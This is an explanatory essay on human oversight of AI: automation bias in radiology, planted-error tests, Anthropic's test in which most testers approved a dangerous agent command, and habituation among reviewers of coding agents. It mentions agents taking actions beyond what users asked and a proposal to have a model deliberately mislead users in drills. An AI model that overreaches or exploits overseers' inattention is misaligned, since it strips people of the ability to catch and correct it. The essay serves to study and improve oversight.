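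It seems odd that false alarms from an AI should lead people to raise fewer false alarms themselves. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers, who suggest that readers may dismiss such prompts. Some of the prompts may also have reassured readers. In an example that the article reproduces, the AI marked three regions on a healthy woman's mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on that mammogram when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. A reader could easily take a score of 10 to mean that the region is probably fine, and clearing the woman would then be another instance of following the AI.

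The readers may also have been less inclined to call women back for further tests on the second reading. They missed more cancers in one group of cases and raised fewer false alarms in another, as would be expected if they needed stronger evidence to call someone back. Everyone did the unaided reading first, so the design can't fully separate the effect of the AI from anything else that changed between the readings.

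Anyone who gives an adviser any weight will do worse when it is wrong, so the 32-point drop doesn't prove that readers trusted the AI too much, even if the AI caused the whole drop. Readers have to weigh that loss against the gain when the AI is right. Suppose the AI's marks raise detection by 10 percentage points for the cancers it finds, and the absence of a mark lowers detection by 32 points for the cancers it misses. Readers then find more cancers overall as long as the AI misses fewer than about 24% of them (10 ÷ 42). In this test set it missed 14 of 40, or 35%, because the researchers had deliberately included many of its mistakes.

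In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane cites a study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's.

### Where the readers looked

Taib and colleagues also recorded the readers' fixations, or moments when the gaze rests on one spot. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.47 fixations per second alone and 0.44 with the AI, or about 12 and 11 fixations over a 25-second reading. On healthy cases with false marks, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Correct suggestions did not change how readers fixated. According to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the researchers attributed the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort" and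 fewer pauses.

These changes are small compared with a 32-point fall in detection, and it would be more useful to know whether each reader's gaze ever landed on the cancer. Researchers who study how radiologists search images commonly divide misses into three kinds: the reader never looks at the tumour, glances at it without recognising it, or studies it and decides that it is harmless. Only in the third kind has the reader examined the evidence and dismissed it. An average fixation rate can't show how many of the missed cancers were of each kind, so the eye tracking makes it more plausible that readers failed to notice the cancers but doesn't establish it.

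In another eye-tracking study, of 12 screening radiologists from ten institutions (HealthDay, *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*, 2025), AI support improved detection. Gommers and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found that radiologists with AI spent more fixation time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. They describe this as a more efficient search, and on average it was. But a radiologist who spends less time on the unmarked parts of the breast is also less likely to find a cancer there. Taib and colleagues may well have observed the same habit, but they looked specifically at the cases where it does harm.

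The British readers knew mammography well but had seldom read alongside an AI, which Hall lists among the study's limitations, so months of habit can't explain their deference. An overseer may already defer to an AI in the first week, and if that week is used as the baseline for monitoring, the initial deference will look normal. Daily use could still increase deference. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warned in an accompanying editorial that experienced readers used to good AI performance might overlook a change after a software update.

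### Seven batches of chest X-rays

Few experiments follow the same people as they get used to an AI, but *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports* (Hong and colleagues, 2025) did. Five radiologists worked through 756 chest X-rays in seven successive batches. For each X-ray, an AI drafted a report of the findings, which the radiologist could approve unchanged or revise.

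Radiologists approved a growing share of AI-generated drafts without changes over the experiment, rising from 54.6% to 60.2%, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The override rate, meaning the share of drafts they revised, therefore fell from 45.4% to 39.8%. Average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds.

The radiologists used the same AI model throughout, so improvements in the AI are unlikely to explain the increase in approvals. A larger share of normal X-rays could have contributed, since radiologists approved 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones. But that share would have had to rise by about 34 percentage points between the first batch and the last to account for the whole increase. A change in the radiologists' behavior more likely explains most of it.

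It is much less clear whether the change was bad. A radiologist can revise a draft because it misses a pneumonia or because the wording is clumsy. Radiologists who stop correcting only the wording will approve more drafts and read faster without missing anything important. Hong and colleagues say that the greater comfort with approving drafts "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy" of the final reports, and they call for studies in real clinics of whether long exposure changes what radiologists accept. Distinguishing a lower false override rate from a lower catch rate would require knowing which revisions in each batch fixed real errors.

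The faster reading is also weak evidence of carelessness, because people speed up at most tasks with practice. A group reading the same batches without drafts would have shown how much of the 6.5 seconds practice alone could save.

### When people trust the machine too little

Deference is not the general rule, since the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues underweighted the AI's predictions. The researchers estimated by how much, using this equation:

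log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds of disease. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have b = 1 and d = 1. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply those odds by ten. The radiologist should then raise the probability to about 71%, but with the estimated weights, raises it only to about 35%.

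Across the whole experiment, seeing the AI's prediction reduced the average gap between the radiologist's assessment and the AI's by 18.3%, but it did not make radiologists more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and fell when the AI was unsure. Radiologists varied in how much weight they gave the AI's prediction, and 48% of them improved with AI.

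The two kinds of experiment contradict each other less than they seem to. A person who gives an AI's advice too little weight overall can still be led into errors, because even a weight of 0.26 pulls their judgment in the wrong direction when the advice is wrong. The form of the advice may also matter. The mammography AI marked places on the image, so the absence of a mark could discourage people from looking at a region. The chest X-ray AI gave a probability for each disease, which has little effect on how a radiologist searches the image.

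People can underweight an AI's advice without distrusting machines. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The same participants gave too little weight to advice in general, so Agarwal's radiologists might have underweighted a human colleague's advice just as much.

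*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the best-known evidence that people reject machines, reports five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. In the first, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. One group watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, another made 15 forecasts themselves, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The first three groups saw the correct answer after every forecast. Everyone then chose whether their bonus, a dollar for each close forecast, would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

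In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model was more accurate than the people. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers' explanation is that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.

Differences in feedback probably explain much of why people are complacent about machines in some laboratory experiments and intolerant of them in others. In these forecasting studies, the experimenter showed participants each of the model's errors. A clerk who approves a bad payment usually hears nothing about it, and a radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for years. People may well lose trust in a machine when they see its mistakes and stop checking it when they don't. If so, the first-failure effect and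 algorithm aversion are closely related, since both involve a sharp loss of trust after a visible error. Overrides in an office could then jump after a well-publicised mistake and fall over the following months if no more mistakes came to light, even though the AI's error rate stayed the same.

Algorithm aversion is also a poor substitute for good oversight. Participants had to use either the model's forecasts or their own for all ten predictions, so they could not accept the model's good forecasts and reject its bad ones. A clerk who stopped every payment after seeing one bad one would have a catch rate and a false override rate of 100%.

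In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This makes override records harder to interpret, because some small changes may reflect a wish to keep some control over the decision rather than a belief that the AI was wrong. It also suggests that an override button could make people more comfortable relying on a system, including one they should be checking more.

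### Seeing a fault and letting it pass

Most of these experiments record only a final answer, so they don't show whether an overseer missed a fault or saw it and did nothing. The 1993 experiments come close to showing that participants failed to notice faults, since detection recovered when they had nothing else to do. Eye tracking could distinguish the two cases if researchers reported, for each missed cancer, whether the reader had looked at it and for how long. Dratsch's experiment and the chest X-ray batches provide no such information.

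Agarwal and colleagues measured radiologists' beliefs separately from their decisions. The radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each disease and also said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. A radiologist who puts the probability at 60% and recommends no follow-up has recognised the danger and decided against acting. The AI changed the probabilities that radiologists gave, so at least part of its influence came before the decision to act. But a low probability could mean either that the radiologist overlooked a shadow on the X-ray or that they saw it and thought it harmless.

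Reluctance to act is hard to study in laboratory experiments because disagreeing with the machine has so few consequences for participants. None of these experiments had a manager who complained about delays or a form to fill in after each override. The machines were also wrong unusually often. The AI's suggestions were wrong in 28 of 60 cases in the British study and 12 of 40 in Dratsch's. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so readers might catch a smaller share of an AI's errors in ordinary screening, where errors are much less common.

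The experiments also cover short periods. Each participant in the flight simulation worked for a total of two hours, and the forecasting studies with students took about 20 minutes. Readers in the British study did two readings six weeks apart, but did not practise with the AI in between. Agarwal and colleagues brought 33 radiologists back for four sessions at least two weeks apart, and found no sign that the order of sessions affected diagnostic quality. But these radiologists had AI predictions for only half of their readings, and stable diagnostic quality does not rule out a change in how readily they contradicted the AI.

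A direct test would be to have radiologists estimate the probability of disease and decide whether to recommend follow-up on comparable cases, before they start using an AI and again after six months of daily use. A control group would do the same without using the AI in between. If the AI group still gave the same probabilities when the AI was wrong but recommended follow-up less often than the control group, that would be good evidence that they had become less willing to act.

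## Tests that plant known errors for the overseer to catch

An employer can measure an overseer's catch rate in ordinary work by hiding known errors in the AI's output and counting how many the overseer stops. Suppose an accounts office manager suspects that the clerk who approves an AI agent's payments is catching fewer bad ones than in January.

The manager first needs a set of errors that a careful clerk could recognise from what is on the screen. These are hard to produce. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, altered 34 of an AI's scores for teaching videos to see whether people with teaching experience would notice. They had to discard eight because experts disagreed about the right score or because nobody could have spotted the error from the video alone. A manager who didn't remove such cases would blame the clerk for missing errors that no one could catch.

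The manager then inserts a faulty payment at a random point in the queue and makes it look like any other. The software is set up so that no money moves, whatever the clerk decides. It logs the clerk's response and, ideally, which documents the clerk opened. The manager repeats this for months, keeping the rate of faulty payments and the average difficulty of the faults constant.

It helps to include some payments that the manager knows are correct, so that the test also measures the false override rate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of people writing with AI help, similarly mixed error-free AI plans with plans containing deliberate bugs so it could identify people who relied on the AI too little as well as those who relied on it too much.

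The manager chooses how many errors to plant and how hard they are to catch, so the catch rate can't fall merely because the agent has started making fewer or subtler mistakes. The two clerks' overrides both fell by about half in a year, but the clerk with the better agent would still catch about 80% of planted errors, while the clerk who had become less willing to intervene would catch about 50%.

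### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have used this method for more than twenty years. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which almost never appear. Threat image projection (TIP) software adds a prerecorded image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the weapon was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. A screener who misses the fake gets a message saying so, as Hofer and Schwaninger describe in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

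The largest study of whether these scores are meaningful is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The system added a fake weapon to the images of 2.9% of bags, so the average screener saw about 345 fakes among roughly 12,000 bags in six months.

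The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the fakes also did better on these tests. A TIP score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. For an average screener, that would mean finding about 85% of real items instead of 79%. TIP scores thus distinguish stronger from weaker screeners fairly well. But screeners caught a larger share of fakes than of real items, so a TIP score of 90% doesn't mean that staff would find 90% of real items.

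A single screener's score also takes a long time to become reliable. Buser and colleagues measured reliability as the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. In the first six months, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 fakes per screener, and 0.8, the minimum psychologists usually want before a score has consequences for someone's job, required 159. By the last six months, the screeners had become so similar that 0.8 required 324 fakes, and 82% of them had not seen that many.

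Over the four years, screeners caught a growing share of the fakes. This offers little reassurance to people who worry that oversight of AI will decline, and the airport records are mostly useful for what they teach about measurement. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or more familiar with the images, of which the airport was replacing as few as 10% a year. The screeners also had no AI to rely on, since their X-ray machines did not detect explosives automatically.

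Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate, because the system counted how many real bags screeners rejected, but many of those contained oversized liquids rather than suspected weapons. Without a false alarm rate, a rising hit rate could mean that screeners were getting better at spotting weapons or just that they were more willing to flag bags.

Changing the stock of planted faults during a study ruins comparisons over time. The US Transportation Security Administration may replace images that screeners nearly always catch with harder ones, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. This keeps the test challenging, but the hit rate can drop after an update even if the screeners haven't changed. An employer who wants to follow overseers for a year should write a large stock of faults at the start and draw from it at random,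 never showing the same person the same fault twice.

The audit also found that screeners can recognise the tester. Local staff had been running covert tests at US airports, and in 2015 the agency hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 of them. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. Officials suspected that some local tests had not stayed secret, and staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after headquarters shared the contractor's findings with the airports.

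Nearly 14% of airports submitted no TIP data in 2013, partly because the agency had switched TIP off on some new X-ray machines with incompatible software. An office that replaces its AI agent could easily lose its planted errors in the same way, just when it most needs to know whether its overseers have adjusted to the new agent.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest test of this kind on people supervising an AI agent. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. In "auto mode", a second AI system, called a classifier, reviews each command instead and blocks any it flags as dangerous.

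Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode let through. Both blocked 137 and both let through 110. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

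With this many testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way, so luck can't explain the low overall figure. The drop from 17% to 5% is also unlikely to be luck, even if the late group had only 100 testers (Anthropic does not give the number). The later commands were probably no harder to recognise, because auto mode did equally well throughout.

The drop from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence that people got worse. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Someone who approves prompts without reading them gets through more of them in an hour, and is therefore more likely to have passed 50 when the dangerous command arrives. Suppose half the testers are careful and catch 29% of dangerous commands, the other half are hasty and catch 5%, and only the hasty ones get past 50 prompts. The early rate would then be 17% and the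 late rate 5%, even though nobody had changed. Long sessions may also have involved different tasks. To rule this out, researchers could randomly assign each tester, before the session starts, to see the dangerous command as the 5th prompt or the 60th, and make sure that everyone reaches the 60th.

The setting could have biased the result in either direction. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. A tester who saw a command to delete a database could reasonably have assumed the database was a dummy and approved a command they might have rejected at home. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful.

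Anthropic published the experiment in its announcement that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans, so it was also arguing for a product change. It didn't report how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands. Those rates matter because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer, agreed that confirmation fatigue is real but noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

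A smaller independent experiment found people to be much better at this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action themselves blocked about 60% of those seven, while an automated reviewer blocked about 54%.

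The gap between 60% and 13.6% isn't surprising, because in Yan's experiment more than a third of the actions were faults, the descriptions were in plain language, and participants had just practised judging similar examples. The 13.6% catch rate therefore describes one kind of fault in one setting, not how often people catch an AI's mistakes in general.

Yan's results also give some reason to doubt that people fail mainly because they see too many prompts. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. Yet about 60% of the overreaching actions went through in this group, and people had approved 133 of those 148 actions when asked.

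### Reliance drills

Anthropic ran its test once, outside anyone's real job. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose making planted errors a routine part of work with AI. They base the idea on phishing tests, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails to see who clicks. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly makes the AI's advice worse and watches whether the user follows it.

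The organisation first decides how bad a mistake must be to count and how much harm a drill could do. After the drill, it checks for damage, including to staff morale, and then helps anyone who relied on the AI too much. That help starts with a warning and can escalate to a course or, if many people fail, to removing the AI. Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills in some settings, such as nuclear command, where they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

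In the main example, a doctor uses an AI to draft replies to patients' emails. In one of every thousand drafts, the AI deliberately includes a small piece of false medical information. If the doctor tries to send it, the system can stop the email and point out the mistake. The doctor can suspend the drills when something urgent comes in.

Hunter and colleagues outline a trial but report no drills with real staff. In the trial, at least 150 medical students would answer difficult questions for an hour. Some would work without AI, some with it, and some with it after an early drill and feedback. This would show whether a drill makes people more careful within the hour, but not whether the effect lasts for months.

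One weakness of the drills as a way of tracking change is that failing one doesn't by itself establish over-reliance. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following the AI on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A doctor who sends a draft with a planted error might have made the same mistake without the AI, perhaps because they didn't know about a new drug interaction. Establishing over-reliance also requires knowing how doctors do unaided.

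The other weakness is that the AI writes the errors. Hunter and colleagues suggest instructing a language model to mislead the user as convincingly as possible. In their demonstration, the model wrote that the average person has three hearts. A better model will write more persuasive falsehoods, so doctors' catch rate could fall after an upgrade even if they read every draft as carefully as before. The hospital could then mistake harder errors for less careful reading, which is the confusion that planted errors are supposed to remove. It could avoid this by having people write and grade the errors in advance.

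### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose an employer wants to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. The usual standard is a test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of planted errors needed in each of the two periods is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

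Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% false alarm rate, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the numerator is (1.27 + 0.53)², or about 3.25. Dividing by 0.04 gives 81.2, so the employer needs 82 planted errors per period.

If the employer relied on natural errors, and the AI made one error in every thousand actions, collecting 82 errors would take about 82,000 actions per period. Someone would also have to audit all 82,000 to find the errors. A clerk who handles 2,000 payments a month would need 41 months to finish the first period. Planting an error in 2% of payments produces 82 in about two months.

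| Fall in catch rate | Planted errors per period | Actions per period with natural errors at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 50% | 39 | 39,000 |
| 80% to 60% | 82 | 82,000 |
| 80% to 70% | 294 | 294,000 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,094 | 1,094,000 |

Detecting a fall half as large in the share of planted errors that overseers catch takes roughly four times as many planted errors. These tests can reveal a large decline within a few months, but only the biggest organisations would detect a slow one of a few percentage points a year.

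The doctor's drills are too rare to show much about any individual. A doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted emails a day would get one drill every 20 working days, and would need about seven years to reach 82 drills. A hospital with 80 such doctors would run about 80 drills a month, enough to notice a large change across the hospital. A single failure is weak evidence, because a doctor who catches 90% of such errors will still fail one drill in ten.

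The formula also treats every planted error as independent evidence. If different people work in the two periods, this makes the required number too low, because one person's answers tend to be similar. With eight planted errors per person and a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person, the employer would need about 1.7 times as many planted errors, or roughly 140 per period.

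### How testing changes the people tested

Overseers may learn to spot the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected threat images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% of the images either had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for fakes projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (2025), found flaws in about one image in six, and these had only a small effect on detection.

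If clerks learn to recognize the tests, they should catch more of the planted errors. This could hide a real decline in the catch rate but is unlikely to create a false one, so a falling rate is more trustworthy than a steady one. The accounts manager could check whether clerks can recognize the tests by showing them a mix of old planted errors and old real ones and asking which are which. If they do no better than guessing, the planted errors are similar enough to real ones.

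A more awkward objection is that planting errors makes errors more common. If the agent gets one payment in a thousand wrong and the manager plants errors in another 2% of payments, the clerk sees about 21 times as many errors. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the clerk's measured catch rate will probably be higher than it would be without the test. Airports use threat image projection (TIP) partly because of this effect.

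A steady planting rate mostly preserves the comparison between January and June, because the inflation applies to both. It also keeps faults from becoming much rarer as the agent improves, since that rarity could itself lower the catch rate. If the agent's error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, faults would become ten times rarer without planting, but with planting at 2%, the total would fall only from about 3% to 2.1%. An employer who wants to know how people behave when faults are very rare instead needs many overseers who each see one planted error, as in Anthropic's experiment.

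Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, as the airport's covert tests suggest. One likely reason is that inserting a mistake is simpler than leaving something out convincingly. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Human overseers may have different blind spots, but a clerk could well catch a wrong amount and overlook a missing approval. A manager can make planted errors more like real ones by copying faults from past incidents, including omissions. If clerks catch almost everything from the start, the planted errors are too easy to reveal a decline until it is severe.

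Planting errors also involves deceiving staff. Hunter and colleagues worry that constant testing will make staff anxious, make some too suspicious of good advice, and lead others to switch to AI tools without drills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors but call this kind of monitoring a form of workplace surveillance, since a manager could reuse the data to judge people's performance. They also point to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to aim at it. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores.

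Most of this harm comes from how employers use the results. Screeners know that TIP exists but not which bag will contain the next fake, which suggests that an employer can announce the programme without making it ineffective. Reporting results only for whole teams would remove most of the reason to cheat, and the results are seldom reliable enough to judge individuals anyway. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a miss with a break, a change of task or retraining. Even an employer who does all this is still asking people to correct an AI that sometimes misleads them on purpose, and some will resent it.

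### Seen and approved, or never seen

A missed planted error shows that the fault got through, but not why. Anthropic interprets high approval rates as a sign that users click reflexively, and the low catch rate in its experiment is consistent with that. But some of the testers who approved the dangerous command may have read it and not understood it, or understood it and not thought it their job to object. Anthropic calls them professional testers, but its chart caption, as Willison describes it, calls them developers, who are more likely to recognize a destructive command. Asking the testers afterwards to sort a list of commands into safe and dangerous would have shown how many couldn't tell the difference.

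Planting faults of different strengths can help to separate inattention from unwillingness. Take the less willing clerk from before and the clerk who read only 53% of the payments, whose override counts were the same. Suppose the manager plants subtle, medium and glaring faults, which look worse than a correct payment by 1.5, 2.9 and 4.5 standard deviations. Signal detection theory then predicts these catch rates:

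| Planted fault | Clerk at the start | Less willing clerk | Clerk who reads only 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 29% | 8% | 15% |
| Medium | 80% | 50% | 42% |
| Glaring | 99% | 95% | 53% |

The glaring faults distinguish the two clerks, while the medium ones hardly do. A clerk with a high threshold still acts on overwhelming evidence, but a clerk who doesn't look will miss a glaring fault as easily as a subtle one. Real people won't fit this pattern exactly. A clerk who skims might notice a payment of ten million pounds without opening the invoice, and a clerk who is frightened enough of the manager will let even that payment through.

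Another approach is to record what overseers think separately from what they do. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, 12 people first scored the teaching videos alone. They then saw the AI's scores, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own. For a randomly chosen planted error and a randomly chosen correct score, there was a 77% chance that they agreed less with the error. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1, the measure used for the clerk, so they could tell planted errors from correct scores, but not reliably.

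The two answers show whether someone doubted the AI's score but moved towards it anyway. They can't show reluctance to intervene, because these people already had their own scores and kept them if they did nothing. When an overseer does nothing, the AI's action usually goes ahead. The researchers could adapt the design by making the AI's score stand unless the expert changed it. An expert who rated a score as clearly wrong but left it in place would then have noticed the error without correcting it.

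The manager could also vary how much effort it takes to stop a payment. For half of the planted errors, chosen at random, the clerk would learn only after pressing stop that it requires a short written explanation, and could then back out and approve the payment. A clerk who backs out has already noticed the fault, so the cause is unwillingness rather than inattention. If clerks backed out of 5% of these stops in January and 30% in June, they would have become less willing to act, even if they were reading every invoice as carefully as before.

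## Approval and interruption records from people supervising coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a programming task, such as fixing a bug, and then reads files, edits code and runs commands by itself. Companies that sell these agents already have records of how people supervise them every day, whereas planted errors require someone to design and run a test. The records cover far more people than any experiment and follow some of them for months, but they seldom show whether the agent's work was right.

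### Five places to step in

Developers can intervene at several points, and interventions at each point leave different records. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes oversight that begins when developers configure the agent and continues while they verify its work.

A coding agent may present a plan before it starts, and the developer can accept it or send it back. While working, the agent may show a permission prompt, which is a request to run a particular command or change a file. The developer can also interrupt the agent without being asked. When the agent finishes its turn (everything it does between one message from the developer and the next), the developer can tell it that the result is wrong. The finished code often goes into a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a reviewer checks before they are added to the project.

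| Point of intervention | What the log shows | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Accepted or sent back | Whether the plan was wrong or just needed a small change |
| Permission prompt | Approved or denied | Whether the developer read the command |
| Interruption | When the developer stopped the agent | Whether anybody was watching the rest of the time |
| Correction after a turn | The developer's next message | Faults the developer never noticed |
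| Code review | Verdict, comments and time of the review | How long the reviewer spent reading |

Developers can write rules that let some commands run without a prompt, or turn the prompts off. Either choice keeps later approvals and denials out of the log. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about these decisions. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference, and that someone who denies a command may be rejecting that one command or the agent's whole approach.

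### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

The most direct evidence on how individuals change comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests that coding agents submitted to public GitHub projects in the first seven months of 2025. It took the 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

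Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change. The shift is modest, but far too large to be luck.

On GitHub, a reviewer can approve a pull request, request changes, or just comment. Most reviews in the early period were comments without a verdict, so an approval rate of 30% doesn't mean that reviewers turned down the other 70%. A pull request can also collect several reviews. If a reviewer comments twice and then approves, the approval rate for that pull request is 33%, compared with 50% if they comment only once before approving. The approval rate could therefore rise simply because the agents needed fewer rounds of correction.

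Yu and colleagues also sorted the reviews into ten bands by how experienced the reviewer was at the time. Between the first band and the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The gap in approvals is more than twice as large as the one between the early and late halves.

The larger gap could be an artifact of how the researchers built the bands. If they ranked all 11,429 reviews by how many the person had already done, the first band would contain roughly everyone's first three reviews, and the last would contain only reviews by the most prolific people. Half of the 400 did 17 reviews or fewer, so they could not appear in the last band. If prolific reviewers had always been more lenient, approvals would rise across the bands even if no one's behavior changed.

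Judging by the figures, the researchers seem to have instead divided each person's own reviews into ten parts, so that everybody contributes to every band. The first five bands average 29.3% and the last five 36.7%, about the same as the early and late halves, as this method would produce. The gap between the first and last bands is wider than the gap between the halves mainly because it compares the two ends of the record. In a steady rise, the first and last bands are nine steps apart, while the averages of the two halves are five steps apart, so a 6.7-point difference between halves implies about 12 points between the ends. The remaining two or three points could easily be due to chance.

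So turnover among reviewers probably explains little of the 14.5-point gap. The study still has some selection bias, because it excludes anyone who disliked reviewing agents' code and stopped after five reviews.

### Did the reviewers change, or the code?

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: justified trust, a workload so heavy that reviewers let more through, and habituation.

The researchers favor habituation over justified trust as the explanation, mostly because reviewers commented less. Inline comments, which reviewers can attach to particular lines of code, fell 22%, from an average of 1.01 per review in the first band to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments. The researchers argue that if the trust were justified, reviewers would approve more but inspect just as deeply.

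But comments measure the problems a reviewer raises rather than the reviewer's effort, and someone who studies every line of a flawless pull request has nothing to write. Comments should also fall as approvals rise, since people write most of their comments when they are not ready to approve. Reviews that did not end in approval fell from 72.1% to 57.6% of the total, a relative drop of 20%. If all comments came from those reviews, at a constant number per review, this drop alone would reduce comments by 20%. That is nearly all of the observed decline in comments, so the decline adds little to what the approval rate already shows.

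The waiting time is just as ambiguous. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. A reviewer who ignores a pull request all day and then spends two minutes on it can produce the same figure as one who works on it until evening. Yu and colleagues think the queue grew and active reading shrank, but the timestamps can't confirm either.

The comparison with human-written code is more useful. In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved 30.7% of the time when an agent had written the code and 37.8% when a person had. By June, their approval rate was about 10 percentage points higher for agents' code than for people's. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, both rates would have risen, so general leniency can't fully explain the change. But the comparison doesn't rule out that the agents improved, and all four in the main analysis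 received updates that year.

Yu and colleagues tried to get around this by testing whether approval changed with the number of reviews a person had done or with the date. They fitted a separate model to each of 343 reviewers. Review count had a positive effect for 65% of them and the date for 46%, which they take as a sign that experience drives the change. But a person's review count rises over time, and 17 reviews from a typical reviewer is very little data for separating the two effects.

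They also found similar rises, of about 9 or 10 points, for three agents among people who had reviewed more than one. This is consistent with a change in the reviewers, but also with most coding agents getting better that year. When they looked at each agent's reviewers separately, only the rise for GitHub's Copilot, 9.1 points, was clearly distinguishable from zero.

The study did not measure code quality over time, a limitation noted in the paper. The typical size of a pull request stayed flat, but a short pull request can still contain very bad code. Tracking the approved code for a few months and counting how much of it later needed repair or removal would do much to show whether quality held up.

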